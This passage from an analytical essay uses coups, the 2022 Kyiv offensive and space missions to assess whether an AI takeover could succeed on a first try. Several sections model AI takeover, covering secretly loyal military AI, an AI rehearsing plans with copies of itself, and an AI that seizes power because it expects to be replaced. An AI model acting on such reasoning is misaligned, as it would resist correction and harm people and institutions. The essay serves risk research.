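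Orbach objects that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and that the list starts too late to include two coups in which ideology mattered a great deal. In the plot against Hitler in July 1944, many officers believed the conspirators' assurances until the radio announced that Hitler was alive. In Tokyo in February 1936, wavering officers turned against the rebels when the emperor, whom they regarded as divine, ordered them to put down the revolt. The colonels' game can accommodate both cases. If each colonel values a shared loyalty to the government at 10 instead of 2, joining becomes worthwhile only when *q* exceeds 0.71. Singh is wrong to dismiss ideology, because it changes how much persuading the plotters must do, but each officer's choice still depends on what he expects the others to do.

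Ghana's 1967 coup attempt, which the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz discusses in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, is harder for Singh to explain. The plotters controlled the broadcasts and spread enough confusion to discourage senior officers from resisting, but some loyal mid-ranking officers then arrested the plotters.

### Moscow in 1991 and Turkey in 2016

On 19 August 1991 a group of Soviet leaders, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, announced that Mikhail Gorbachev was too ill to govern and sent tanks into Moscow. They had confined Gorbachev to a holiday home in Crimea. Communist Party leaders had removed Nikita Khrushchev in a somewhat similar way in 1964, after calling him back from a holiday. According to Rabinowitz, all the high-level officers supported the 1991 coup, so by Singh's rule about rank it should have been one of the coups most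 likely to succeed.

The plotters held the ruler and controlled the tanks and the main television channels, but they had not arrested Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic. Neither Khrushchev nor the men who removed him had faced such a rival. Yeltsin reached the parliament building and denounced the coup from the top of a tank. In Singh's account, as Orbach summarises it, Yeltsin's supporters then spread the story that the plotters were feeble old men whose soldiers were deserting in large numbers. The story was largely false, but the plotters came to believe it. They were almost certain that their troops would disobey an order to storm the parliament, so they called off the attack at the last moment, and the coup soon collapsed.

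The 1991 Soviet coup failed at the step of persuading the army that the plotters had already won. Capturing Gorbachev did little to help, because Yeltsin could also claim to speak for the state. The plotters never tested whether their soldiers would obey, and nobody can be sure what would have happened if they had.

Turkish officers had much more experience to draw on. Esen's *Civil Military Relations in Turkey* lists military interventions in 1960, 1962, 1963, 1971, 1980 and 1997. When part of the army attempted a coup on the night of 15 July 2016, soldiers occupied the state broadcaster and made a presenter read out a statement that the military had taken control. They also entered the studios of CNN Türk and the offices of the newspaper *Hürriyet*.

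This was just what Singh's theory recommends, but it did not work. The plotters failed to capture President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who appeared on television by video call from a phone and urged people to go into the streets. Crowds surrounded the tanks, and all the major opposition parties condemned the coup. Seizing the state broadcaster had worked for the generals in 1980 because it was the only broadcaster in the country, so they could silence everyone else. By 2016 Turkey had many private channels and most people carried a phone, so seizing it no longer had that effect.

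Other steps then went wrong because of earlier ones. Turkish investigators say that the plotters had planned to start at three in the morning but began several hours early because they feared discovery. The tanks therefore appeared while people were still awake. The chief of the general staff, whom the plotters had captured, refused to join them. Aircraft attacked targets in Ankara, whereas earlier Turkish coups had been bloodless or nearly so. Singh told WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook* that such violence is a sign of weakness, because strong plotters need little force. Officers who were still undecided that night could have heard the bombs and also concluded that the plotters were weak.

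Orbach concludes that nobody can now control all the channels of information in a modern country, and that each side has to compete to be believed while the other is still talking. If that is right, plotters can no longer rely on controlling information, the technique that Singh's evidence supports best, but they still need people to believe them.

### Could anyone have predicted the outcomes?

A forecaster who knew only the plotters' rank would have predicted the wrong outcome in Moscow but probably the right one in Turkey in 2016. Middle-ranking Turkish officers had failed in coup attempts in 1962 and 1963 and abandoned another in March 1971, though junior officers had led a successful coup in 1960. The timing of the 2016 attempt would have been harder to foresee. Quartz's *Coups d'etat have become less common but more successful*, published just after it, reports that the previous coup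 attempt in Western Asia was in Qatar in 1996.

Researchers have built statistical models of which countries are at risk of a coup, but nobody seems to have published a test of advance forecasts of who would win. Singh's theory is difficult to use for such forecasts because it depends on what officers believe about each other during a few hours of confusion. It is easier to say after a coup that the losers failed to look like winners. Giving every coup a 50% chance of success would be right on average but wouldn't distinguish the coups that succeed from those that fail.

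The even split may not even measure how difficult coups are. Plotters choose when to act, and they do not act at random. Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, argues that they move at the first moment when their prospects justify the risk of hanging, so the success rate reflects what they stand to gain and lose. In the simplest version, an attempt is worthwhile when

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

where *p* is the chance of success, *G* the gain from winning and *L* the loss from failing. If the two are equal, plotters will act once their chance passes one half. If failure would cost nine times as much as success would bring, they will wait for a chance of 90%.

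This theory would explain why the success rate has stayed near one half while attempts have become rarer, though other explanations are possible. It also makes the rate a poor guide to an AI's chances. An AI that expected its developers to replace it next month would have little to lose and might act on a small chance of success, while one that was growing stronger and had time would wait for a large one.

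The theory does not establish how accurately plotters predict their own chances. Half of them would fail if they all knew their chance was 50%, but also if they were all certain of victory for no good reason. A count of successes therefore cannot show how well plotters understand their situation. The Moscow coup at least shows that experienced commanders with years of information about their own army could misjudge it, or lose confidence in it, within three days.

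### Soldiers who need no persuading

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove the need for other people's cooperation to stage a coup. Established democracies rarely have military coups, because their soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If robots and drones replaced the soldiers, whoever controlled the machines would not have to win over any officers.

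The report describes four ways of getting such control. A head of state could openly command military AI systems trained to obey that one person. A developer could build in a secret loyalty, which AI systems would pass on as they helped design their successors. Someone far better at hacking than anyone else could take over the military systems. Or a small group could secretly build its own robot army. The first three require an army that already uses fully autonomous weapons widely, which was a long way off when the report came out.

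If one of these plans worked as described, the historical success rate would be irrelevant, because the plan would remove the step at which the coups in Moscow and Turkey failed. But it would also add new steps. Someone using secret loyalties would have to hide them, get the systems past the army's tests, wait for the army to deploy them and rely on them all to respond correctly to an order they had never received. No coup plotter has done any of this. Forethought itself noted in April 2025 that the deception researchers could then train into AI systems was basic and easy to discover. It was unsure whether detection methods would keep up as the systems improved.

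Machines would make rehearsal much easier, however. A plotter who asks a colonel whether he would join a coup risks being reported, so he cannot test the colonel's response repeatedly. Anyone with a private copy of the model that controls the army's drones could run it through a simulated coup thousands of times and correct the faults. The least predictable step in a coup would then become one of the best tested, to the extent that the simulation resembled the real event. The risk would also be more concentrated, because soldiers decide separately, while a flaw that the tests missed would affect every copy of the model at once.

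The change from soldiers to machines would probably come in stages, with both serving side by side. Davidson told Filan that it might be enough for 10% of the machines to be secretly loyal, if the other 90% were designed to do nothing during a constitutional crisis. That condition matters a great deal because others may resist a coup, as the presidential guard did in Niger and loyal units and crowds did in Turkey. If the other 90% of the machines were built to defend the lawful government, they would greatly outnumber the plotters' machines and, unlike soldiers, would act regardless of who looked likely to win. Designers may still prefer inaction, since a machine that decides for itself which government is lawful is also dangerous.

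Leaders already in office might need less. Davidson distinguishes military coups from executive coups, in which elected leaders gradually remove the courts, legislators and officials who could block them, as happened in Venezuela. Powell and Thyne's list leaves out executive coups because nobody unseats the leader. Such leaders now need many supporters to accept each new measure, but AI officials might carry out the measures without objecting. AI could also help a new ruler keep power. Davidson describes a military government in Ghana that had to hand power back because so much of society was dissatisfied with it. Strikes and refusals would matter less if AI could do the work.

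Hacking alone would achieve less than this. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about Anthropic's Mythos model, argues that as hacking abilities like the model's spread, a much smaller coalition will be able to disrupt politics at a moment it chooses. That is plausible, but the soldiers in Niger disrupted the capital for hours and still failed to take power.

### From one state to the world

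Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses the Chilean coup of 11 September 1973 as a precedent for a sudden AI takeover. Salvador Allende's coalition had increased its share of the vote to 44% six months earlier, but Allende could do little once the armed forces had turned against the government, and a 17-year dictatorship followed. Chin accepts that people carried out the whole coup, but suggests that an AI might one day organise something similar by coordinating people remotely. Chile is a good precedent for how quickly a government can fall and how long the result can last, but a weaker one for a takeover by an AI, because the coup's leaders included the commanders of the army and the air force, who already had the authority to give their forces orders.

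It was also a coup in one country. Forethought argues that very rapid progress in AI might give one country extreme dominance over all the others, so that people who seized power in the United States, or possibly China, could go on to control the rest of the world. The chance of a world takeover by this route is

P(world) = P(coup in the leading state) × P(control of the rest | coup)

Hundreds of past cases bear on the chance that a coup succeeds, although AI might change that chance a great deal. None bear directly on the chance that a successful coup leads to control of the world, since nobody has ever gained such control. Estimates of this second chance have to rest on arguments about how large a military lead AI could provide. Even if the coup were certain to succeed, the overall chance of a world takeover would be no higher than this second chance.

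Singh's explanation of coups does not extend easily to this stage. Officers in one country belong to the same army, and they give way partly because they would rather accept a government they dislike than fight their own comrades. Foreign armies don't have that reason. Outside powers already intervene in much smaller crises, as Nigeria did in Benin and Russia in Niger. Governments might still submit one after another if each came to believe the others were about to, as officers do in a coup. But a coup leader has to appear victorious for only a night or two, mostly to officers from a single army. An AI takeover would have to look successful to several governments with nuclear weapons, which would have much longer to check whether it was.

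## Russia's attempt to seize Kyiv in 2022

Armies sometimes use coup-like methods to try to replace a foreign government. On 24 February 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine and sent troops towards the capital, Kyiv, hoping to take it within days and replace President Volodymyr Zelensky's government with a pro-Russian one. The troops never got into the city, and by early April they had left the region around it. Most steps of the plan resembled steps that had worked in earlier Soviet or Russian operations, so the attempt is a good test of whether familiar steps, taken together, have a predictable result.

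Few people predicted the result. Jack Watling, in *Why didn't Ukraine fall?*, recalls that a week before the invasion Washington and Moscow both expected Kyiv to fall within 72 hours. Washington expected this even though US and British intelligence had obtained the invasion plan. The military historian Frederick Kagan told The Philadelphia Inquirer in April 2022 that he knew of no other case in which a major power had chosen when to invade and failed so badly.

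### The plan and its precedents

Two reports from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, describe the plan in detail. *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues, 2022) draws on captured Russian orders and Ukrainian military data. Zabrodskyi and colleagues call it testimony rather than scholarship because much of the evidence is secret and two of them took part in Ukraine's wartime decisions. *Preliminary Lessons from Russia's Unconventional Operations During the Russo-Ukrainian War* (Watling, Danylyuk and Reynolds, 2023) draws on captured documents and interviews with Ukrainian security officials. Both accounts therefore come largely from the Ukrainian side.

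In July 2021 the FSB, Russia's main security service, began planning the occupation. Its agents inside the Ukrainian state were to stir up political unrest, then cut local commanders off from Kyiv and urge them not to fight. Missiles and aircraft would knock out the air defences. Helicopters would land airborne troops at Hostomel, an airport with a long runway about 12 miles from the centre of Kyiv, and transport aircraft would bring in more. Armoured columns would drive to the city from Belarus and Russia, the first arriving within 13 to 18 hours. Special forces would capture or kill the country's leaders, and pro-Russian members of parliament would form a "Movement for Peace" to ban resistance. The planners expected to be clearing out the remaining scattered units by the tenth day and to be ready to annex Ukraine by August.

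*The Battle of Hostomel Airport* (Collins, Kofman and Spencer, 2023) calls this approach "stereotypical" of earlier Soviet and Russian operations. In August 1968 Soviet airborne troops seized Prague's airport, more troops flew in, and soldiers arrested the reformist leader Alexander Dubček while other Warsaw Pact forces crossed the border. In December 1979 Soviet troops flew into Kabul, stormed the palace of the Afghan ruler Hafizullah Amin, killed him and installed a replacement. In early 2014 Russian soldiers without insignia took over Crimea, then part of Ukraine, almost without fighting.

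| Step in 2022 | Nearest precedent | How close it was |
|---|---|---|
| Agents discourage resistance | Crimea 2014 | Similar method, but Crimea had more Russian sympathisers and the government in Kyiv was only days old |
| Airborne troops open an airfield | Prague 1968 | Similar method, but nobody defended Prague's airport |
| Columns drive to the capital | Prague 1968 | Partial, because Czechoslovakia's leaders had told their army not to resist |
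| Special forces remove the leaders | Kabul 1979 | Weak, because Amin had invited Soviet troops in and some were guarding his palace |
| A friendly government takes over quickly | Crimea 2014 | Weak, because Crimea had about two million people and Ukraine about forty million |

The last step had gone badly even in the successful operations. The Soviet Union needed eight months to replace Dubček, and in Afghanistan it fought for nine years and then withdrew.

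No national army put up much organised resistance in any of the three cases. According to Watling and colleagues, 11 Russian attack helicopters and eight transport aircraft entered Ukrainian airspace on their way to Crimea in February 2014, and Ukraine's air defences held their fire only because the heads of the General Staff refused to give the order to shoot. An airlift like that depends on the other side deciding not to fire. The planners of 2022 had good precedents for landing at an undefended airfield, but could learn little from them about landing under fire. They also had a precedent for failure. Collins and colleagues compare the 2022 attack with Russia's first attempt to take Grozny, the Chechen capital, in 1994, when an assault into the city centre from several directions went badly.

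### From the airfield to the city

Russian missiles missed the barracks at Hostomel early on the first morning. When about 34 helicopters arrived at around eleven, the defenders were already in position and had parked trucks on the runway. About 200 defenders, mostly conscripts and support troops, faced 200 to 300 elite airborne soldiers. One conscript shot down an attack helicopter, which crashed on the runway and became another obstacle. The defenders then ran low on ammunition and withdrew, and the Russians held the airport by about one in the afternoon.

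The transport aircraft carrying the reinforcements turned back. Collins and colleagues count 18 aircraft carrying about 1,000 soldiers, while a case study from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, gives figures of up to 41 aircraft and 4,000 soldiers. The reason they turned back is unclear. Ukrainian artillery may have made the runway too dangerous, or Russian commanders may have feared losing the aircraft. That evening Ukrainian troops counterattacked, and before leaving they shelled and bombed the runway until no transport could land. A Russian column recaptured the airport the next morning but could no longer use it for an airlift.

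North of Kyiv, the Russian columns outnumbered the Ukrainians by 12 to 1, which should have made up for the missing aircraft. But they were driving in road formation, with orders to bypass any resistance, and many soldiers arrived in towns with unloaded weapons. Zabrodskyi and colleagues report that their maps were so old that whole towns were missing. Units crowded onto the same roads and blocked the junctions. Some soldiers asked residents where they were, which gave away their position to Ukrainian artillery.

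The delay gave Ukraine time to make the later steps harder. The authorities in Kyiv handed out about 25,000 rifles. On the second day, a businessman who organised off-road races north-west of the city persuaded the commander of the ground forces to let his team blow up a dam on the Irpin river. According to the Modern War Institute, the water spread from a channel 10 to 20 metres wide to more than 400 metres in places, which let Ukraine's small force concentrate on the likely crossings.

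The agents also depended on the troops arriving on time. Many people in their networks did not know they were working for Russia, because they took orders from, or sold information to, a senior Ukrainian official who had a handler in Moscow. A policeman might think it harmless to sell a file to another department, but refuse once he realised it could guide tanks into his city. Watling and colleagues think many would have collaborated anyway if Russian soldiers had controlled the streets. When the troops failed to arrive, many networks went quiet or dissolved.

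The invasion of southern Ukraine gives some support to this explanation. Russian forces advanced quickly there from Crimea, took the city of Kherson with little fighting and found enough collaborators to run an occupation. The comparison is imperfect because no major Ukrainian units defended the approach from Crimea, and the air defences in the south were older and less mobile. Still, the same method had very different results depending on whether the troops reached their objectives.

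Such interactions can also help a plan. Suppose that three steps each have a one-in-two chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that all three succeed is one in eight, but if success at the first guarantees the other two, it rises to one in two. Collins and colleagues argue that the first assault was not bound to fail, and that an early Russian entry into Kyiv might have set off a chain of events in Russia's favour. Linking the steps may therefore have improved the odds of a quick victory, while leaving Russia little to fall back on after an early failure.

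### What the planners got wrong about Ukraine

The planners' central mistake was misjudging Ukrainians' loyalty. FSB surveys had found that Ukrainians cared little for politics and distrusted their leaders. The answers may have been honest, but people gave them before the invasion, so Lucas's objection applied. Agents probably exaggerated their influence, and former Ukrainian officials living in Moscow had an obvious interest in an invasion. Senior Russian intelligence officers noticed that the promised unrest had not happened and recommended waiting until the summer, but the government went ahead.

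The two groups of analysts disagree about how much this mistake mattered. Collins and colleagues consider the political assumptions most important because they shaped the whole operation. Zabrodskyi and colleagues think the FSB's misreading of Ukrainian society did much less damage than the failure to ask what would happen if any assumption was wrong. They found no fallback plan, no points at which commanders were to reconsider, and no sign that an independent team had tried to find flaws in the plan. They conclude that the plan could have worked if the army had carried it out competently.

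Both explanations are needed. The belief that Ukrainians would not fight explains why soldiers drove towards Kyiv with unloaded weapons, and the lack of a fallback explains why they kept trying to follow the original plan after it had failed. By the third day Russian commanders could see that something had gone seriously wrong, but they needed most of March to regain control of their ground units. The air force, whose crews flew from bases outside the confusion, changed its tactics within days. At Mariupol, where the Russians expected fierce resistance, they adapted quickly and eventually took the city, but the siege lasted until May, so it does not show that better-prepared troops could have taken Kyiv in three days.

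Russia's method had succeeded in Crimea in 2014 because nobody fired, but it was much less reliable in 2022, in part because Ukraine had also spent eight years preparing to fight. Ukraine had created five new artillery brigades, and its officers had spent months at a time facing Russian positions in Donbas, the eastern region where fighting had continued since 2014. In the last days before the invasion, the army moved ammunition, aircraft and air defences away from their usual bases. Russian strikes hit about 75% of the fixed air-defence sites in the first 48 hours, but only about 10% of the mobile ones. Two artillery brigades then played a large part in stopping the advance on Kyiv.

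Ukraine's leaders had learned less than its soldiers. They expected the main attack in Donbas and kept about half of the army's combat brigades there. *On the Front Lines of Kyiv* (Areh 2026), a study based on interviews with 37 people, notes that the CIA's director visited Kyiv in January 2022 and reportedly told Zelensky that the Russians would try to seize Hostomel airport. The army nevertheless left the airport to conscripts, and Ukrainian investigators say its managers refused to let the National Guard prepare defences there. The police took the warnings more seriously and arrested dozens of suspected saboteurs in the week before the invasion. Foreign intelligence and luck at Hostomel therefore account for part of Ukraine's success.

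### The cost of keeping the plan secret

A very small group drew up the invasion plan. Even deputy heads of branches in the Russian General Staff learned of it only days beforehand, and most units received their orders a day or less before crossing the border. This secrecy helped deceive Ukraine. Its intelligence officers overheard that the Russian troops north of Kyiv did not expect a war, and took this as evidence that the force was a diversion. Because the soldiers did not know they were about to invade, they also went in without enough food, fuel, ammunition or working communications.

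Secrecy also prevented a full rehearsal. The airborne troops regularly practised helicopter assaults, but Collins and colleagues found no evidence that the units sent to Hostomel knew the plan early enough to practise that one. Russia did rehearse some other parts of the plan. It practised moving the army into place during the build-up on Ukraine's borders in spring 2021, and the FSB held wargames with airborne troops for missions to kill or capture prominent Ukrainians. But nobody rehearsed the whole sequence, in which the links between steps would have mattered most. Secrecy kept out critics as well, because specialists often did not know what their technical judgements were for.

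Any secret plan that needs many people may face the same trade-off between rehearsal and secrecy. Suppose that each person who knows a plan has one chance in a thousand of giving it away. With 100 people informed, the plan stays secret about nine times in ten, but with 5,000, it stays secret less than one time in a hundred. About 50,000 Russian troops took part in the attack on Kyiv. Russia gave up rehearsal and still failed to keep the plan from Washington and London.

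An AI that gave most of the work to copies of itself could rehearse with them in private, but it could not rehearse with people who served the plan unknowingly. Like the Ukrainian policeman, these people might be reliable for years and then stop cooperating as soon as they understood what they were part of.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026 US forces seized Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, in Caracas and flew him out to face drug and terrorism charges in New York. The operation was secret too, but the soldiers who had to enter the building had practised for it. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reports that they trained on an exact replica of Maduro's safe house, and that a small CIA team had been in Venezuela since August studying his habits. General Dan Caine, the most senior US officer, said the forces had rehearsed repeatedly for months and were "set" by early December,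 according to Fortune (2026).

More than 150 aircraft took part, suppressing Venezuela's air defences and supporting the commandos. According to an analysis by Josh Luberisse, summarised in Small Wars Journal (2026), the commandos achieved complete surprise and got Maduro out in under three hours. These early accounts rely heavily on American officials, who had reason to praise the operation, but nobody disputes that it achieved its immediate aim. The commandos had to hold one building briefly, and they did not need Venezuelan officials or soldiers to change sides.

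The state Maduro had led stayed in place. Delcy Rodríguez, his vice-president, became acting president and still held that post at the end of October. Xinhua's *Venezuela's acting president says "revamped" electoral body to organize future elections* (2026) reports that she promised elections under a reformed authority and ordered a review of state assets that the government might sell or return to former owners. According to MercoPress' *I am the right person* (2026), she set no date for the elections and argued that only someone who knew the state from the inside could lead the transition.

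Washington may have gained influence over Venezuela's government, but capturing Maduro did not put Americans in charge of its ministries, courts or army. US forces could learn from rehearsals how long it took to get through a steel door, but not whom Venezuelan officials would obey the next morning. The Soviet plotters of 1991 confined Gorbachev but misjudged whom officials would obey afterwards. Russia's plan for Kyiv depended on predicting correctly both whether its forces could capture Zelensky and whom Ukrainian officials would then obey, and capturing him would have settled only the first question.

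## Space missions that had to work the first time

Like coup plotters, spacecraft engineers often get only one attempt, after testing most of the parts separately. Both sides of the dispute about AI takeover cite spaceflight for this reason. Yudkowsky points to the loss of Mars Observer, and Carlsmith to the success of the moon landing. Spacecraft engineers, however, have no human opponents like those who upset the plans for Moscow and Kyiv.

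### The loss of Mars Observer

NASA launched Mars Observer in September 1992 to study Mars from orbit. To save money, it adapted a communications satellite and added systems from weather satellites, as Drew Ex Machina's *First Pictures* (2023) recounts. The flight went fairly smoothly for eleven months. On 21 August 1993, three days before the probe was due to enter orbit, it began a programmed sequence to pressurise its fuel tanks with helium. Small explosive charges would open the valves. Engineers feared that the shock might damage the transmitter, so they had set the probe to switch it off for ten minutes, but they never regained contact.

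NASA's *Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board Report* (1993) identifies a leak as the most probable of about 60 possible causes. The investigators had no wreckage and no data from the moment of failure. The main engines burned a fuel and an oxidiser that ignite on contact. One-way valves were supposed to keep the oxidiser out of the pipes that carried helium to both tanks. The board thought that some oxidiser had seeped back through these valves during the voyage and condensed in the cold pipes. The helium would then have pushed it into the fuel, and the reaction would have burst a pipe and sent the probe spinning. The board calculated that 20 milligrams of oxidiser could release enough heat to take nearly all the strength out of a centimetre of the titanium pipe.

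Engineers accepted the valves for Mars Observer "by similarity" because they had worked in Earth orbit. But a slow leak matters little on a satellite with warm pipes that operators purge regularly. On Mars Observer, the valves had to stay tight for eleven months in the cold. The original flight plan was to pressurise the tanks five days after launch. Engineers postponed this because of a problem on the earlier Viking missions to Mars, in which salts from leaking propellants could make a pressure regulator leak. The delay exposed the valves to conditions that nobody had tried.

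Nobody could have rehearsed the whole voyage on Earth. The complete spacecraft spent 300 hours in a vacuum chamber during testing, compared with about 8,000 hours in flight, and no laboratory can produce months of weightlessness. The probable fault was easier to test. After the loss, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which ran the mission for NASA, tested identical valves for no more than 300 hours. The results implied that a gram or two of oxidiser would have leaked through in eleven months even if every valve worked normally.

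A fairly short test could have revealed the danger, which makes Mars Observer a weaker example of a new danger that no precaution could have caught. Engineers would still have had to pick that test from many others before they knew what would go wrong. Even knowing about the leak would not have let them predict the loss with confidence. When Air Force researchers mixed the two liquids in similar pipes, ten of the twelve trials produced no significant pressure pulse. The leak also remains unproven. Malin Space Science Systems' *The Loss of Mars Observer* (1995) reports that JPL's own inquiry added two other possibilities, that the probe may have lost both its computers or both its transmitters.

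NASA's board also criticised the decision to turn off the transmitter. If the probe had carried out the sequence in stages and reported after each one, engineers might have noticed a fault and corrected it. But the link used to send repairs can also fail. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* gives the example of the Viking 1 lander, which had worked on Mars for six years when engineers sent it new battery software in 1982. The update overwrote the instructions for pointing the antenna, so the engineers could not send a fix.

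### The first Ariane 5

Europe's Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to software that had worked well on Ariane 4. Here too, a component with a good record was used in new conditions, but this time investigators could establish the cause because they recovered the guidance units from a swamp near the launch pad.

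One part of this software aligned the guidance unit before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that the launch team could restart an interrupted countdown quickly. The team had used this feature once, in 1989. The feature served no purpose on Ariane 5, but engineers kept it, presumably because they did not want to change software that worked.

Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times faster than Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off, a number related to that speed became too large for the software to convert, and the backup guidance computer shut down. The primary guidance computer shut down a twentieth of a second later for the same reason. The rocket's main computer then read an error report as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a turn that had not happened.

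The programmers had identified seven variables that might cause this type of error and protected four of them, leaving out the others partly to save computing capacity. They believed the number related to horizontal speed would stay well within its limit, and on Ariane 4 it did. But the companies and agencies involved had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the guidance unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit on it. Engineers simulated the complete flight many times, but with software substituting for the real unit. The inquiry board found that they could have included almost all of the real unit and detected the fault. When investigators later ran the unit's software with data from the actual flight, it failed in the same way.

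The backup was useless because it ran the same software. If two units fail independently, each once in a thousand flights, both will fail on the same flight only once in a million, but a shared design error can disable both at once. Copies of an AI checking one another's plans would have the same weakness.

### The flights before Apollo 11

Wernher von Braun's engineers at NASA planned to test the Saturn V moon rocket in steps, adding one working stage at a time. George Mueller, who took charge of crewed spaceflight in 1963, overruled them. His *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule* (1963) required NASA's centres to fly the complete rocket, with a spacecraft on top, from the first launch. NASA called this "all-up" testing.

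According to *NASA's Gutsy First Launch of the Saturn V Moon Rocket*, von Braun's team preferred to make only one major change between tests. That makes it easier to find the cause of a failure. But Apollo Explorer's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* points out that a test rocket with dummy stages would have had a different shape and moved differently in flight, because upper stages full of water would have been much shorter than stages full of liquid hydrogen. All-up testing showed how the parts worked together, and the engineers planned 4,098 measurements on the first flight to help them trace any fault, according to American Spacecraft's *Apollo 4*.

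| Flight | Date | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 4 | November 1967 | Complete Saturn V, with no crew |
| Apollo 5 | January 1968 | Lunar module, the landing craft, in Earth orbit with no crew |
| Apollo 6 | April 1968 | Second uncrewed Saturn V; three engines failed in flight |
| Apollo 7 | October 1968 | Crew in the main Apollo spacecraft, in Earth orbit |
| Apollo 8 | December 1968 | Crew on a Saturn V, and in orbit around the Moon |
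| Apollo 9 | March 1969 | Crew flying the lunar module, in Earth orbit |
| Apollo 10 | May 1969 | Lunar module descends to about 15 km above the Moon |
| Apollo 11 | July 1969 | Final descent, landing and take-off from the Moon |

Apollo 6 showed the value of testing the whole rocket without a crew. The first stage vibrated violently, two second-stage engines shut down early, and the third-stage engine would not restart. NASA's *55 Years Ago* explains that a leaking fuel line disabled one second-stage engine, and incorrect wiring then shut down another. Testing one engine alone would not have revealed the wiring mistake. The fuel lines had passed their ground tests because frost on the cold metal damped the vibration. In the vacuum of space no frost formed, and the lines shook until they failed.

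Ground tests had therefore missed an effect of space, as they probably did with Mars Observer's valves. This time NASA had flight data, no crew in danger and more rockets. Over 1,000 engineers worked on the vibration alone. They tuned the first-stage engines to different frequencies and used helium in the oxygen lines to absorb shocks. Others redesigned the fuel lines. Engineers fired the modified stages on the ground in August 1968, and the next Saturn V took the crew of Apollo 8 to the Moon. That was a large step after a flawed test, and Mueller said in Air & Space's *A&S Interview* that he had spent about four months studying it.

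When the sixth Saturn V launched Apollo 11 in July 1969, nobody had flown the last 15 kilometres down to the lunar surface, landed there or taken off again. Even these steps were partly familiar, since five robotic Surveyor probes had landed softly on the Moon and Neil Armstrong had practised the Moon landing on Earth in a jet-supported trainer. But no rehearsal could fully reproduce a take-off from the Moon, and the engine for it had no backup.

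During Apollo 11's landing, the lunar module's computer gave several overload alarms, and the planned course led to a field of boulders. Controllers let the descent continue, partly because they had a list of alarms they could ignore. They had made the list after a similar alarm led them to call off a simulated landing unnecessarily earlier that month. Armstrong flew past the boulders and landed with less than a minute of fuel to spare. The mission succeeded despite errors in its planners' predictions because the crew had fuel in reserve and could steer around obstacles they saw.

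### The James Webb telescope

NASA could not work up to the James Webb Space Telescope in this way, because it built only one. The telescope was too wide for any rocket, so it launched folded up on 25 December 2021. It then had to open a 6.5-metre mirror and a sunshield the size of a tennis court on its way to a point about a million miles away, where no astronaut could reach it.

Unfolding the James Webb Space Telescope depended on 344 items with no backup, known as single-point failures, and the failure of any one would probably have ended the mission (Kalia, Evans and colleagues, *Managing Risk for the James Webb Space Telescope Deployment Mechanisms*, 2022). A Mars landing has about a third as many, according to NASA's science chief, Thomas Zurbuchen, in Many Worlds' *The Many Ways The James Webb Space Telescope Could Fail* (2021). All the telescope's deployment mechanisms worked on the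 first attempt.

The 344 items involved 178 release devices, which held parts of the folded telescope in place and then let go on command. Kalia and colleagues estimate that each device had a reliability of between 0.9994 and 0.9996. If their failures were independent, the chance of all 178 working was

0.9994¹⁷⁸ ≈ 0.90 to 0.9996¹⁷⁸ ≈ 0.93

A very long chain of steps can therefore be likely to succeed, but only if the steps are far more reliable than the 0.99 in the earlier twenty-step example. Engineers could not establish such reliability just by repeating a step, because they would need to see about 6,000 successes in a row to be 95% confident that a device works 9,995 times in 10,000. Kalia and colleagues instead modelled the device's fuse wire, and used manufacturing records to estimate how often workers made mistakes and how often inspectors missed them.

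Engineers tested the telescope and its instruments for weeks in a vacuum chamber in Houston, and unfolded the sunshield several times in California. The complete observatory, once opened, would not fit in any vacuum chamber, and no equipment could cancel gravity's effect on such a large, flexible structure. Leitner and Hyde, two NASA engineers from outside the project who assessed its risks, explain in the magazine *Aerospace America* how gravity could make a test on Earth misleading. It might pull tight a cable that would be slack in space, and the sunshield might need that tension to open fully.

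Each practice unfolding of the sunshield produced some surprise that engineers wanted to correct. Practising until everything went smoothly would have meant more folding and handling, which damaged the material. Leitner and Hyde concluded that another full test would almost certainly increase the risk. The designers had left room for error, so the telescope could tolerate some stray light, imperfect images and temperatures that were slightly off.

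Leitner and Hyde estimated a 0.1% to 2% chance that an interaction the tests had missed would end the mission. Their estimate covers only that kind of failure, so it doesn't contradict the higher risk implied by the figures for the release devices. The successful unfolding is weak evidence for either estimate, since a telescope with a 10% chance of failing would also work nine times in ten.

Testing caught many ordinary mistakes on the James Webb Space Telescope. Dozens of the sunshield's screws came loose in a vibration test, and engineers damaged propulsion valves by cleaning them with the wrong solvent. A review board found that human errors had added $600 million and 18 months to the project. At the launch site, specialists checked about 600 points on the telescope. Once it was in space, controllers could pause between steps, and they did so to check its condition before tightening the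 sunshield's layers. When they finished on 4 January 2022, more than three-quarters of the 344 critical items had worked, Physics World reports. Controllers can't intervene like this during a Mars landing, which takes about seven minutes, because a radio signal can take up to 20 minutes each way, according to Nautilus' *This Mars Probe Went Missing*.

Webb was a more unusual machine than Mars Observer or Ariane 5, yet it succeeded where they failed. Its engineers knew that weightlessness would change how the parts worked together, and they designed the connections and safety margins for that. The valves on Mars Observer and the software on Ariane 5 had worked so well before that nobody checked carefully whether the new conditions were different. A plan made of known parts is most dangerous when one of them is used in unfamiliar conditions and nobody notices. However, this pattern comes from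 a few famous missions, and hindsight makes it look clearer than it was. If one of Webb's cables had jammed, investigators would probably have found an overlooked warning there too.

### How often do Mars missions succeed?

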